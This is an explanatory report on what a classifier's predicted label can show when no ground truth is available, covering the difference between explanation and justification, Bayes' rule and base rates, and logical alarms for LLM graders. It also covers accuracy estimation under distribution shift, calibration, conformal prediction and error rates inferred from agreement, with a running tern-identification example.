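# What a predicted label shows without ground truth, and what justifies a model's decision

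## Labels, ground truth and the two meanings of "why"

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Spam filters, programs that read chest X-rays, bird-identification apps and many loan-approval systems are classifiers. Developers usually build one by machine learning. They collect inputs that people have already labelled, then adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those labels as often as possible. A user later supplies a new input and gets back a label such as "spam" or "pneumonia", but she cannot tell from the label alone whether it is right. Computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers disagree about what else she needs. Some want a record of the model's past performance, and others want an account of how it arrived at the answer. Still others say she needs independent reasons for accepting the answer, whatever went on inside the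 model.

### From scores to a label

For each input the classifier computes one score per label. Most modern systems then apply a function called softmax, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. With K labels and scores s₁ to s_K, the number for label k is

p_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)),

and the output is the label with the largest p_k. That largest value is the usual *confidence score*. How much belief it deserves depends on its calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy.

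Suppose a classifier can choose only among Caspian tern, royal tern and elegant tern. For one photograph, it produces the scores 3, 2 and 1, which softmax turns into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. For another, it produces 6, 1 and 0, and softmax gives Caspian tern 0.99. The classifier labels both photographs "Caspian tern". A *bare label* is a classifier's output shown without a confidence score, track record or explanation. A user who sees only bare labels cannot tell these two cases apart, because she doesn't know which species came second or how close it came.

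She does not see the list either. The three numbers add up to 1 even if the photograph shows a gull, so a gull is labelled as some kind of tern. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of relevant work in philosophy and psychology, Miller (2018) imagines a program that classifies pictures of arthropods. It labels one picture "spider", and a user points out that an octopus can have eight legs too and asks why the program did not choose that label. The reply is that the program only classifies arthropods, which the user could not have learned from the label alone.

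A *black box*, by contrast, is a model whose inputs and outputs the user can see but whose workings she cannot inspect or follow. The usual cause is the model's size, but Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) note in *Justifiability and AI* that some models are black boxes only because the developer claims them as a trade secret. A black box can still display all its scores, and an app can show only a label even if the model behind it is simple enough to print on one page.

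### Where the right answer comes from

*Ground truth* is the correct answer for an input, where someone has established it independently of the model being judged. Very often that person is an expert, such as an ornithologist labelling photographs or a radiologist labelling scans. Developers treat these labels as the truth. The labels are mostly correct, but experts also face hard cases. In an identification guide to orange-billed terns, Dufour and Crochet warn that bill colour and shape vary more in elegant terns than people usually appreciate, and that some individuals do not differ from lesser crested terns on this feature.

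In other fields the truth is an event that has not happened yet. Babic and his co-authors describe an algorithm from Stanford University that uses a patient's health records to predict death within the next 3 to 12 months. Each prediction can be checked only after doctors have made the care decisions it was meant to inform. A bank may never learn whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid, because he did not get the loan.

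A laboratory test can settle some questions that experts cannot, though the answer may come years later. Over several decades, birdwatchers in western Europe reported large terns with orange bills that looked like elegant terns, a species of the Pacific coast of North America. In *Multi-locus barcoding confirms the occurrence of Elegant Tern in Western Europe*, Dufour, Pons and colleagues sequenced one mitochondrial gene and six nuclear loci to check the presumed identity of four such birds. According to Historical Rare Birds' *Elegant Tern*, a page on British records of the species, British sightings were accepted only after that paper came out in 2017. One of those sightings was of a male photographed at Dawlish Warren in Devon on 18 May 2002, which had gone fifteen years without an accepted identification.

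Developers test a classifier on inputs for which they have the ground truth, but people use it on inputs for which they don't, since they would otherwise have little need for it. Whether the ground truth is available depends on who is using the classifier and when. A beginner has to trust a bird label that an ornithologist may be able to check at a glance.

### One tern, three questions

The rest of this report uses an invented example in which a user photographs a bird on a California beach and a bird classifier labels it "Caspian tern". The bird is actually an elegant tern. All About Birds' *Caspian Tern Similar Species Comparison* describes elegant terns as smaller and slimmer, with a long, slender, slightly curved bill, and Caspian terns as bulky, with a very heavy, bright-red bill. The user doesn't know these differences and can't tell the two species apart. Her difficulty is common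 because, as Audubon's *The Big Tern Cheat Sheet* puts it, most terns seem to have a black cap, a white and gray body and a long pointy bill. She would have found the label "elegant tern" just as plausible.

She could ask whether the label is correct, which is a question about the bird. Answering it for this one photograph is *verification*. The label is wrong, but she can't tell that from the output.

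She could also ask why the model gave that label, which is a question about the model. Perhaps low evening sun had reddened the bill in the picture, or perhaps most of the training photographs with that kind of sand in the background showed Caspian terns.

Or she could ask why she, or anyone, should act on the label. The answer depends on what she plans to do with it. Recording it in a private notebook requires less justification than reporting it to a survey of breeding colonies.

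Answering one of these questions need not answer the others. If the classifier had labelled 97 of the last 100 tern photographs correctly, the user would have good reason to write "Caspian tern" in her notebook, even though the label is wrong and she doesn't know how the model arrived at it. If a developer instead traced the label to the sand, the user would know why the model gave it and would have reason to distrust it. The same reliance on sand could also lead the model to label a real Caspian tern correctly, but on poor grounds.

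Even a correct output can leave open what to do. Babic and colleagues observe that explaining to a patient how a model made its mortality prediction does nothing about the harm that the news may do to the rest of his life. Whether to tell him at all is a separate question. Their other case is an algorithm that decides who receives a donated organ. The main issue there is whether the resulting distribution is acceptable, and no later event or laboratory test will show whether it is.

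### How explanation and justification came apart

In English, we use "why" to ask both about the model and about acting on its output. Miller reports that the philosopher Daniel Dennett found two meanings in the word. It can mean "how come?", a question about the process that led to something, or "what for?", a question about the reason for it. For example, planets are round because of physics and chemistry, which answers "how come?", while ball bearings are round because their designers wanted them to be, which answers "what for?".

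Some answers seem to address both meanings of "why". In Miller's arthropod example, the user asks why an image is labelled "spider" rather than "beetle", and the program answers that the animal has eight legs. This can be read as a report of what the program computed, but it is also a reason a zoologist would accept, so the two questions are easy to confuse. The difference becomes clear when the user asks how the program knows that spiders have eight legs. The answer is that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training set were labelled "spider". That is a complete enough account of the program, but it supports the label only if the people who labelled the training set identified spiders correctly.

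Researchers on expert systems, programs that applied rules written by specialists, met this problem in medicine. William Swartout, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked on a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. Its toxic dose is close to its useful one, and patients differ in their sensitivity to it. In the spring of 1979, he had medical students and fellows run the program and say their questions aloud, and he tried to answer them himself. The trials were informal, and he did not formally analyze the transcripts. Some questions were about method, such as how the program had calculated a target level of the drug. Others showed confusion about what the program was asking. But one subject, reading the recommendations, wanted to know why anyone would temporarily reduce the dose. The answer was that the patient was facing surgery, which can increase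 sensitivity to digitalis.

Some programs of the time answered questions with canned text that a programmer had written in advance, so they could give the reason about surgery only if someone had foreseen the question. Others translated their code, or a trace of its execution, into English. Translation could answer the questions about method but not the one about surgery, because whoever wrote the rule had used the medical fact behind it without including that fact in the program, which ran without it. Swartout drew the distinction in *Producing Explanations and Justifications of Expert Consulting Programs* (1981) and developed it in *XPLAIN* (1983), which became the standard reference. He wrote there that a justification tells why a system's actions are "reasonable in terms of principles of the domain". He compared the older programs to a cook who follows a recipe and bakes a good cake without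 knowing what the baking powder is for. He also predicted that most physicians would reject a program that only collects data and returns a final answer, since they expect a human consultant to defend his advice.

XPLAIN, the system that gave the paper its title, dealt with the problem by keeping the reasoning that programmers normally throw away. A second program, an automatic programmer, wrote the digitalis advisor, starting from abstract goals and drawing on two stores of knowledge. One held textbook facts, such as what causes what in the heart, and the other held methods, such as how to anticipate a patient's sensitivity to a drug. The automatic programmer recorded how it combined the two at each step, and XPLAIN answered the doctor's "why" from that record.

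A typical image classifier has nothing of the kind. Training adjusts millions of numbers to fit labelled pictures, and nobody derives those numbers from facts about terns' bills. Reasons for believing the label "Caspian tern" have to come from outside the model, even if they happen to match something inside it.

Miller takes the definition now in common use from Biran and Cotton's *Explanation and justification in machine learning* (2017). In his wording, a justification "explains why a decision is good" but does not necessarily aim to describe the actual process of deciding. This is looser than justification in Swartout's XPLAIN, which recounted reasoning that had gone into the program. A justification in Biran and Cotton's sense can be sound even if the model used no part of it.

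Babic and colleagues restate the distinction in terms from moral philosophy. A *motivating reason* is what moved someone to act, and a *normative reason* is one that counts in favour of the act. They imagine a man who suspects he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood to have it tested, because that is less trouble than seeing his doctor. His motive fully explains the donation but does not justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting other patients at risk. They would judge algorithms the way an appeals court reviews a trial judge's decision, by examining the reasons in her written opinion and not her private motives.

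They concede in a footnote that the analogy has a limit, because evidence that the judge had taken a bribe would matter. So an explanation can affect a justification, at least by destroying it, as the discovery about the sand destroys the justification for the tern label.

### The words as used from here on

Authors have never agreed on these meanings. Swartout himself counted justifications as one sort of explanation. Ferreira and Monteiro (2021), in *The human-AI relationship in decision-making*, found that some researchers treat "justification" and "explanation" as synonyms, some treat justification as a sub-theme of explanation, and others treat the two as separate categories. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) calls any explanation of a specific decision a "justification", so an account of the sand in the tern photograph would count as one. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*,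 finds that the related terms "interpretability" and "explainability" are still used inconsistently.

From here on, an *explanation* is an account of why the model produced its output. A *justification* is a set of reasons for holding that the output is correct or the decision right, whether or not the model used them. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation reports what the model actually did. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) gives the example of an explanation that mentions "employment stability" when the model does not use it. This explanation is unfaithful, though employment stability might still be a good reason for the decision. A justification does not have to be faithful to the model, but it needs true premises that support its conclusion.

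Under these definitions, the same material can be a justification or an explanation. Ferreira and Monteiro discuss CheXplain, a prototype that helps physicians read chest X-rays and shows them contrasting example images. Its designers class those images as justification because they come from outside the X-ray being read. If someone presents the images as the reason for the model's output, they are an explanation, and it is fair to ask whether the output depended on anything like them.

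Most explanations of image classifiers take one of three forms. A *heatmap* marks the parts of an image credited with influencing the label, for instance by colouring the tern's bill red. A *written explanation* gives an account in words, such as "this is a Caspian tern because it has a heavy red bill". An *example-based explanation* shows labelled cases that resemble the input, usually from the training data, such as four photographs of other birds labelled "Caspian tern".

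## What can be proved about a label when there is no answer key

The user on the California beach can't identify the bird herself, and she doesn't know how often the classifier is wrong or how common Caspian terns are there. A label alone gives someone in her position no reason to think it is right rather than wrong. The proof is short and does not depend on how the classifier works.

### Two worlds with the same label

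Two possible worlds can match in everything the user has in front of her, even though the bird is a Caspian tern in one and an elegant tern in the other. The same classifier receives the same pixels in both, so it computes the same scores and outputs "Caspian tern" both times. The user might apply a rule to the output to decide whether to believe it. However elaborate the rule is, it gives the same verdict in both worlds, and that verdict is wrong in one of them.

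The classifier is a function f that computes a label f(x) from an input x. The correct label y is used in training, but it is not an input to f afterwards. Changing y while keeping f and x fixed cannot change f(x) or anything the user works out from f(x) alone.

The argument applies only to people who have no other way of ruling out one of the worlds. An ornithologist could rule out the Caspian world, because a bill that slender cannot belong to a Caspian tern, but the user can't do so by looking at the photograph.

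Collecting more predicted labels does not help the user either. Talwar (2026) proves this for classifiers with two labels in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*. In the proof, an evaluator has some correctly labelled inputs and wants to estimate how often the classifier errs. She can run the classifier on as many other inputs as she likes, but she doesn't learn their correct labels. Suppose two rules for telling the species apart both fit her labelled examples but disagree about some other birds, and the classifier follows one of them. The classifier makes no errors if that rule is true and some errors if the other is, but it gives the same answers to her queries in both cases. If there is a fixed chance that the labelled examples leave more than one rule open, her estimate cannot converge on the true error rate, however many queries she makes.

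Labelled examples can also mislead an evaluator if the developer trained on them. Talwar describes two classifiers that both answer every test item correctly, although one does well on all other inputs and the other does badly. An evaluator who sees only the test answers cannot tell which one she has. The exception is a task where users mostly send the same few inputs. Riders repeatedly ask a transit app's chatbot "How much is a monthly pass?", and a correct answer is equally useful to them whether or not the chatbot memorised it. Photographs of terns hardly ever repeat, so the evaluator of a bird classifier needs labelled photographs that the developer has not used.

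An evaluator can detect some mistakes without an answer key if she knows what form the correct rule takes. One of Talwar's examples is a parity rule, which outputs 1 if certain positions in a string of 0s and 1s contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. If two strings are added position by position, with 1 + 1 counting as 0, the correct answer for the resulting string is the sum of the two strings' correct answers, added the same way. If a classifier's three answers break this pattern, at least one is wrong. Nobody has a comparable equation for labelling terns, and even with parity, a classifier that follows the wrong parity rule, based on different positions, passes every such check. The evaluator still needs labelled examples to catch it, and the number she needs grows with the length of the strings.

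### What error rates and base rates add

A user can estimate how likely a label is to be right if she knows how often the classifier errs and how common each answer is. Linn, Tzafrir and Gueron (2020), in *The Sky Has Its Limits in COVID-19 Testing*, give the example of a virus test, which is in effect a classifier with the labels "positive" and "negative". Their test has a sensitivity of 90% (90% of infected people test positive) and a specificity of 90% (90% of uninfected people test negative). They apply it to 1,000 airline travellers, of whom 1% are infected. Of the 10 infected travellers, 9 test positive, but so do 99 of the 990 who are uninfected, so only 9 of the 108 positive results, or 8.3%, are right. If half the travellers were infected, the same test would produce 450 correct positives and 50 false ones, so a positive result would be right 90% of the time.

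The general formula is Bayes' rule:

P(infected | positive) = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)),

where the base rate is the share of travellers who are infected.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* sets out the Bayesian account of evidence, in which an observation supports a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when its rivals are. A positive result is nine times as likely for an infected traveller (90%) as for an uninfected one (10%), so it multiplies the odds of infection by nine. The odds go from 1:99 to 9:99 at a base rate of 1%, and from 1:1 to 9:1 at a base rate of 50%.

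A test that comes out positive equally often in infected and uninfected people multiplies the odds of infection by one, so it provides no information. Linn and colleagues note that a test can also be misleading, with positive results more common among the uninfected. A user who doesn't know the error rates can't tell whether a positive label should raise her confidence, lower it or leave it unchanged.

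Sensitivity and the base rate both come from ground truth. To measure sensitivity, someone has to test people already known to be infected, and to find the base rate, someone has to establish what share of the population has the disease. The base rate also has to fit the place where people use the classifier. Linn and colleagues point out that a study of 100 infected and 100 uninfected people sets the prevalence at 50% by design. Similarly, a developer who tests a bird classifier on equal numbers of Caspian and other terns could find that 90% of its "Caspian tern" labels are right. If the classifier had the same error rates on a beach where one tern in a hundred is a Caspian, 8.3% of those labels would be right.

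People easily overlook this step. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* gives the example of a screening test that comes out positive for about 86% of men who have prostate cancer. The 86% applies only to men who have the disease, and most men who take a screening test do not, so a positive result doesn't mean that a man almost certainly has cancer.

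One could reply that hardly anyone knows as little as the user in the proof. A real user may reason that a popular bird app would have lost its users by now if it were usually wrong. That inference is fair, and it makes the label evidence for her, but it relies on ground truth indirectly, because other people must have compared the app's labels with real birds. Some philosophers, called reliabilists, would say that the app's reliability is enough to justify her belief, even if she knows nothing about its record.

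Knowing the rates does not help her find the errors. Each of the 108 travellers with a positive result has the same 8.3% chance of being infected, and nothing in the results separates the 9 who are infected from the 99 who are not. An airport that goes by the label alone can either quarantine all 108, 99 of them needlessly, or let them all fly, including the 9 who are infected. If half the travellers were infected, it would make sense to believe every positive result, but 50 of the 500 would still be wrong and look the same as the rest.

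A label alone is evidence that the answer is right only if the user knows something about the classifier's error rates and the base rate. Even then, the evidence is equally strong for every input that receives that label, so the user can't tell from the label which of those inputs are misclassified.

The claim does not cover a user who can judge the input unaided, as the ornithologist can, because her own judgment serves as the ground truth. Some outputs take no expertise to check. Talwar mentions models that generate web addresses, where anyone can check whether the address exists. A beginner could also reject "Caspian tern" for a photograph of a dog, but she needs help with the cases she finds hard, and for those she has only the label.

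### Marking a test without the answers

In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) works out how much a user can infer about a classifier's score from its answers alone. In his running example, a classifier sorts ten items into two classes, a and b, answering "a" four times and "b" six times.

An evaluation of the classifier consists of three numbers: how many items truly belong to a, how many of those the classifier got right, and how many of the b items it got right. Before anyone looks at the answers, there are 286 possible evaluations. The classifier gave only four "a" answers, so it can't have got more than four a items right, and for the same reason it can't have got more than six b items right. These two inequalities leave 210 evaluations. (The paper's text also prints 285 and 235 for these two counts, but direct counting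 gives 286 and 210.)

An equation reduces the possibilities further. Every "a" answer is either correct or given to an item that truly belongs to b, so the number of a items the classifier got right plus the number of b items it got wrong must equal four, the number of "a" answers. Corrada-Emmanuel gives an example that this excludes but both inequalities allow, in which seven items belong to a and the classifier got three of those and one b item right. If only one of the six "b" answers is correct, the other five were given to a items. Together with the three correct "a" answers, that makes eight a items instead of seven.

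The equation leaves 35 possible evaluations. Zero to four of the "a" answers could be correct, which gives five options, and zero to six of the "b" answers could be correct, which gives seven. Each combination fixes how many items belong to a, so the total is five times seven, or 35.

Reducing the possible evaluations from 286 to 35 still leaves every score from 0 to 10 possible. If the answer key matches the classifier's answers on all ten items, the score is 10. Each item on which the key has the opposite class instead lowers the score by one, down to 0 when all ten are opposite. The counts also don't make a middling score more probable than a perfect one. Five of the 35 evaluations have a total of 5 and only one has a total of 10 because there are five ways to divide five correct answers between the two classes, but only one way to divide ten.

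Even a little ground truth narrows the possible scores. If the user knew that six of the ten items belong to a, the equation would require equal numbers of correct "a" and "b" answers, leaving only 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as possible scores. An earlier paper on the same approach, *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023), distinguishes consistency from soundness. Anyone can check without an answer key whether a set of marks is consistent with the answers, but establishing that the marks are true requires the key.

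### Disagreement and agreement

Adding a second classifier lets us rule out some combinations of scores without knowing the correct labels. If two classifiers give different labels to the same photograph, at least one of them is wrong, so they can't both be perfect. The more they disagree, the more combinations we can rule out. Suppose they sort ten photographs into two classes and disagree on four. Exactly one of them is wrong on each of those four, so they make at least four errors between them and can't both score 9 or more.

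But if the two classifiers give the same ten answers, they must have the same score, which could be anything from 0 to 10. Corrada-Emmanuel writes that complete agreement excludes no possible evaluation, though strictly speaking it excludes those in which the two scores differ.

Most people would feel more confident if a second app also labelled the bird "Caspian tern". Philosophers have studied the same intuition with witnesses to a crime who independently tell the same story. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Erik Olsson's *Against Coherence*, Olsson showed that the witnesses' agreement supports the story only if each has some credibility on his own. Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* reports the same result from formal work on probability. By Bayes' rule, two independent witnesses who each multiply the odds of the story by nine together multiply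 them by 81, but two who each multiply the odds by one leave them unchanged. The user would therefore have to know that each app is at least somewhat reliable, and that they don't make the same mistakes, before she could treat their agreement as evidence.

Methods that estimate accuracy from unlabelled data add assumptions of this kind. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) assumes that the classifiers' errors are independent. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) uses the intuition that classifiers which agree are more likely to be correct.

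### Alarms for models that grade other models

Developers often use one large language model to grade the output of another, because panels of human graders are slow and expensive. Someone then has to check the grader, and if they use a third model, that model needs checking too. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) applies the counting method to this problem. The method fits because graders often choose from a short list. In MT-Bench, a benchmark for such judges, a judge compares the outputs of two models and picks model A, model B or a tie, so it is a classifier with three labels.

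The user first sets a requirement, for example that each of two graders be right on more than half of the items where A is truly better, and likewise for B and for ties. A program then goes through every possible count of A's, B's and ties in the answer key, and checks whether both graders could have met the requirement, given how often they chose each label. A test with 25 items has 351 such counts. If the key were 25 A's, for instance, a grader who chose A only five times could be right on at most 5 of the 25 items. If there is no count under which both graders could pass, the program raises an alarm. Corrada-Emmanuel calls this a *no-knowledge alarm* because it uses no information about the subject of the test. If the test has a correct key, the alarm goes off only when at least one grader has failed the requirement.

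Corrada-Emmanuel demonstrates the alarm on 25 comparisons from MT-Bench. One grader, GPT-4, chose A 4 times, B 18 times and a tie 3 times. The other, the majority verdict of the benchmark's creators, was A 5 times, B 10 times and a tie 10 times. Measured against the votes of other human experts, which serve as ground truth, GPT-4 was right on only 14% of the ties and the creators were right on only 25% of the A's. The alarm does not use the experts' votes, but Corrada-Emmanuel reports that it would still go off for any accuracy requirement above 46%.

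The published counts do not support that figure. Suppose the key contained 6 A's, 15 B's and 4 ties. GPT-4 could have been right on 4 of the A's, all 15 B's and 3 of the ties, and the creators on 5 of the A's, 10 of the B's and all 4 ties. Both graders would then be right on at least two-thirds of the items with each label, so the alarm should not go off at 46% or 50%. This key is also consistent with the counts of how the two graders' choices paired up item by item.

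The alarm does go off when the required accuracy on each label is above two-thirds. GPT-4 chose A four times, so if it was right on more than two-thirds of the true A's, there are at most five of them. The creators chose B ten times, which by the same reasoning allows at most 14 true B's, and GPT-4's three ties allow at most four true ties. These limits add up to 23, but the test has 25 items. The principle therefore holds, but the alarm is weaker in this example than Corrada-Emmanuel reports. A user who required only 50% would have had no warning, although GPT-4 was right on only 14% of the true ties.

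Comparing answers item by item can catch failures that the totals miss. Suppose two judges each choose A ten times and a tie ten times on a 20-item test, but disagree on every item. Their totals are identical, so judging by the totals alone, both could be perfect. But at most one of them can be right on each item, so they have at most 20 correct answers between them and can't both score above 50%.

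When an alarm goes off, the user knows that at least one judge has performed below the required standard, but not which one or on which items. If no alarm goes off, both judges may still be wrong in the same way. Corrada-Emmanuel compares the alarms to smoke alarms, which can't determine the cause of a fire or put it out. The documentation for his NTQR software, *Logic tools to make your AI safer*, restricts the software to research and education for now and warns against relying on it alone.

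The answer key may also be wrong. Human experts agreed on only about 80% of the MT-Bench comparisons, and some of those comparisons may have no correct answer. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024) proposes using the method when an evaluator suspects that an existing key is wrong or has been tampered with. The evaluator treats the key as one more classifier. If the alarm doesn't go off for two judges but does when the key is added, then the key or at least one of the judges fails the requirement, and the counts aren't enough to tell which.

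## What past labelled data, confidence scores and other classifiers add

Unlike the user on the beach, the developer of a bird classifier usually has photographs with known labels, on which she has measured the error rate. She may also have the classifier's confidence scores and the outputs of other classifiers. Each of these can make a predicted label evidence of the bird's species, but only under an assumption that she cannot confirm from unlabelled photographs alone.

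### When a measured error rate carries over

Suppose the developer tests the classifier on 1,000 photographs, 200 of Caspian terns and 800 of elegant terns. For simplicity, suppose it judges each bird only by its bill, outputting "Caspian tern" if the bill looks heavy and "elegant tern" if it looks slender. It labels 90% of each species correctly. It therefore outputs "Caspian tern" 260 times, of which 180 are correct, and "elegant tern" 740 times, of which 720 are correct. The overall error rate is 10%.

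Users then upload 1,000 new photographs, and the classifier labels 500 of them "Caspian tern". Something has changed, but the developer has no correct labels for the new photographs, and two explanations fit this result.

Perhaps more Caspian terns have arrived, but each species still looks the same in photographs. Statisticians call this *label shift*, a change in the mix of correct labels without a change in the inputs that go with each label. If so, 500 "Caspian tern" labels imply that there are 500 birds of each species and that the classifier makes 100 errors.

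Or perhaps the birds are the same and users have started choosing pictures in which the bill looks heavy. This is *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs changes but the chance of each correct label given the input does not. A heavy-looking bill still belongs to an elegant tern in 80 cases out of 260, and a slender-looking one to a Caspian tern in 20 out of 740. With 500 photographs of each kind, the expected number of errors is 500 × 80/260 + 500 × 20/740, or about 167. That is an error rate of 16.7%, compared with 10% under the previous explanation, even though the photographs look the same in both cases.

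Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved the general result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose a developer knows perfectly both p_s(x, y), the distribution of inputs and correct labels in her old data, and p_t(x), the distribution of inputs in use. She can still work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the new data only if her assumptions leave a single possibility for p_t(y|x), the probability of each correct label given each new input. Anyone who knew p_t(y|x) could also build the best possible classifier for the new data, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as building that classifier.

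Their own example replaces the heavy or slender bill with a measurement that follows a bell curve for each of two classes. Class 0 makes up a share α of the old data, and the new measurements look like a mixture with share β. Under either assumption, the developer can estimate the new error rate by reweighting her old errors. Under covariate shift, an error on input x gets weight p_t(x)/p_s(x). Under label shift, it gets weight β/α if the input belongs to class 0 and (1 − β)/(1 − α) if it belongs to class 1. In the tern example, each of the 80 elegant terns mistaken for Caspians gets weight 500/260 under covariate shift but only 500/800 under label shift.

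Garg and colleagues state that the two results differ for every classifier. This is slightly too strong, because the results are the same if the classes were equally common in the old data and the classifier divides the classes halfway between the two curves. But no method can be right under both assumptions in general, because it would have to return two different answers for the same data.

### Estimating accuracy from a confidence threshold

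The same paper proposes a practical estimate called Average Thresholded Confidence, or ATC. The developer first picks a score s that tends to be high when the classifier is right. One choice is the confidence score itself. Another is negative entropy, the sum of p_k log p_k over all labels, which is higher when the probability is concentrated on a few of them. She then takes labelled photographs that she did not use in training and finds the threshold t at which

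share of old inputs with s < t = share of old inputs that the classifier got wrong.

Finally, she applies the same threshold to the unlabelled photographs:

estimated error rate = share of new inputs with s < t.

Suppose the classifier got 100 of 1,000 old photographs wrong, and exactly 100 of the 1,000 have a confidence below a threshold of 0.72. If 2,300 of 10,000 new photographs fall below 0.72, ATC estimates an error rate of 23%. Some of those 2,300 will be right and some photographs above the threshold will be wrong, so the threshold doesn't identify which photographs are misclassified. The estimated error rate is accurate as long as those two numbers are about equal.

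In tests on images and text, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. On new versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, its estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 5.8 to 6.5 for four earlier methods. ATC did much worse when the new data contained kinds of object that were absent from training but fell under the same broad labels. For example, a classifier might learn the label "tern" from photos of Caspian and royal terns, then be given photos of elegant terns. On one such test, of non-living objects, ATC was off by 18 points, which was still better than the alternatives.

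The proof explains why some failures are unavoidable. ATC uses only the scores on the new inputs, so in the tern example it gives the same estimate whether the true error rate is 10% or 16.7%. Garg and colleagues also analysed a simple case with two features, one that separates the classes and one that only tends to occur with them, as sand might with Caspian terns. ATC is accurate there if only the second feature's link to the label changes, but it overestimates accuracy if the clearest examples of the first feature disappear from the new data.

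*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) refines such estimates by combining confidence with dispersity, roughly how widely a classifier's predictions spread across the available labels, and needs no extra training. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), work in this area has still mostly relied on strong assumptions about where a change originates, commonly that the chance of each label being correct for a given input has not changed. That paper considers cases where the population changes and data quality deteriorates at the same time.

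### What calibration adds

An overall error rate applies equally to every output, like the 8.3% chance of infection that all 108 travellers with a positive test shared. A confidence score can separate them. A classifier is calibrated if

P(label is correct | confidence = c) = c

for every value of c. Labels with 95% confidence are then right 95% of the time and labels with 60% confidence 60% of the time, so a user with time to check a few photographs can start with the second group.

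Raw softmax outputs often fail this test, and developers correct them with labelled data. A common method, *temperature scaling*, divides every score by the same number T before applying softmax. The scores 3, 2 and 1 for Caspian, royal and elegant tern gave probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With T = 2 they give 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, which lowers the confidence without changing the label. The developer picks the T that makes confidence most closely match accuracy on her labelled photographs.

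Calibration alone does not make a confidence score useful. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and gives every label a confidence of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the user find the errors. Even when calibrated scores vary, each one gives only the accuracy of a group of labels. About 20 of every 100 labels scored 0.8 are wrong, and the score doesn't show which ones.

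Calibration can also fail when the data change. If a classifier were calibrated on new data, its average confidence there would equal its accuracy. Garg and colleagues applied temperature scaling on the old data and found that the two still differed by an average of 6 points on the new versions of ImageNet, 13 on satellite images and 30 on the unfamiliar non-living objects. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* reports that many calibration methods still perform poorly under distribution shift.

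A user can also ask a language model how confident it is. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) tests this and other confidence signals on medical questions for which every vote gave the same answer. On a scale where 0.5 means chance and 1 means perfect separation of right answers from wrong ones, the model's stated confidence scored 0.60. The probability the model had assigned to its own text scored 0.68 on these questions, but did no better than chance over all questions. Separate experiments are needed to find out whether people use a good confidence score well.

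### A guarantee for sets of labels

*Conformal prediction* replaces the single label with a set of labels and guarantees that the set will include the correct one at least a chosen fraction of the time. Suppose the developer chooses 90%. She takes 99 labelled photographs that she did not use in training. For each, she computes 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label, so a large number means the classifier did badly. She sorts the numbers from smallest to largest and takes the 90th. In general, with n photographs and a tolerated failure rate α, she takes the number at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

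If the 90th number is 0.80, the set for a new photograph contains every label with a probability of at least 0.20. The set is "Caspian tern or royal tern" for the photograph with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and only "Caspian tern" for the one with 0.99 on Caspian tern.

The proof assumes only that the new photograph comes from the same source as the 99. Its number, if anyone could compute it, would then be equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would have at least a 90% chance of being in the first 90. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is badly calibrated or inaccurate, though an inaccurate classifier will produce large sets.

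The 90% is an average over many draws of labelled and new photographs, not the chance that this particular set is right. If the first photograph showed the user's elegant tern, the set "Caspian tern or royal tern" would leave out the correct answer without breaking the guarantee, which allows for one failure in ten. The failures can also be concentrated in one group. If 900 of every 1,000 photographs show Caspian terns, the other 100 show elegant terns, and the set is always right for Caspian terns, the guarantee is met even if the set is wrong for every elegant tern, in which case someone who photographs only elegant terns would get a wrong set every time.

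Distribution shift removes the guarantee, because a photograph from a different source is no longer equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking.

### Error rates from agreement

When classifiers disagree, a developer can use counting to rule out some combinations of accuracy scores without assuming anything about how the classifiers err. If she assumes that their errors are independent, she can calculate their actual error rates using only how often they agree.

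With two possible labels, two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong. Platanios and colleagues showed in 2014 that their agreement rate is therefore

a₁₂ = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and e₁₂ is the share of inputs on which both are wrong. If the errors are independent, e₁₂ equals e₁ × e₂, and the equation becomes

2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂).

A third classifier gives three equations with three unknowns, which is enough to calculate all three error rates without true labels. Suppose three bird apps sort the same photographs into Caspian and elegant terns. The first and second agree on 74% of them, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The left-hand sides of the equations are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (1 − 2e₁)² = 0.64, so 1 − 2e₁ = 0.8 and e₁ is 10%. The other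 two error rates are 20% and 30%.

The square root could also be −0.8, which gives error rates of 90%, 80% and 70%. The developer rules this out by assuming the apps do better than chance.

Jaffe and colleagues estimate each classifier's sensitivity and specificity separately, along with the base rate. These are the numbers needed to apply Bayes' rule. Their method needs at least three classifiers whose outputs are independent given the correct label, and most of the classifiers must be better than random. The error in the estimates then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of unlabelled inputs.

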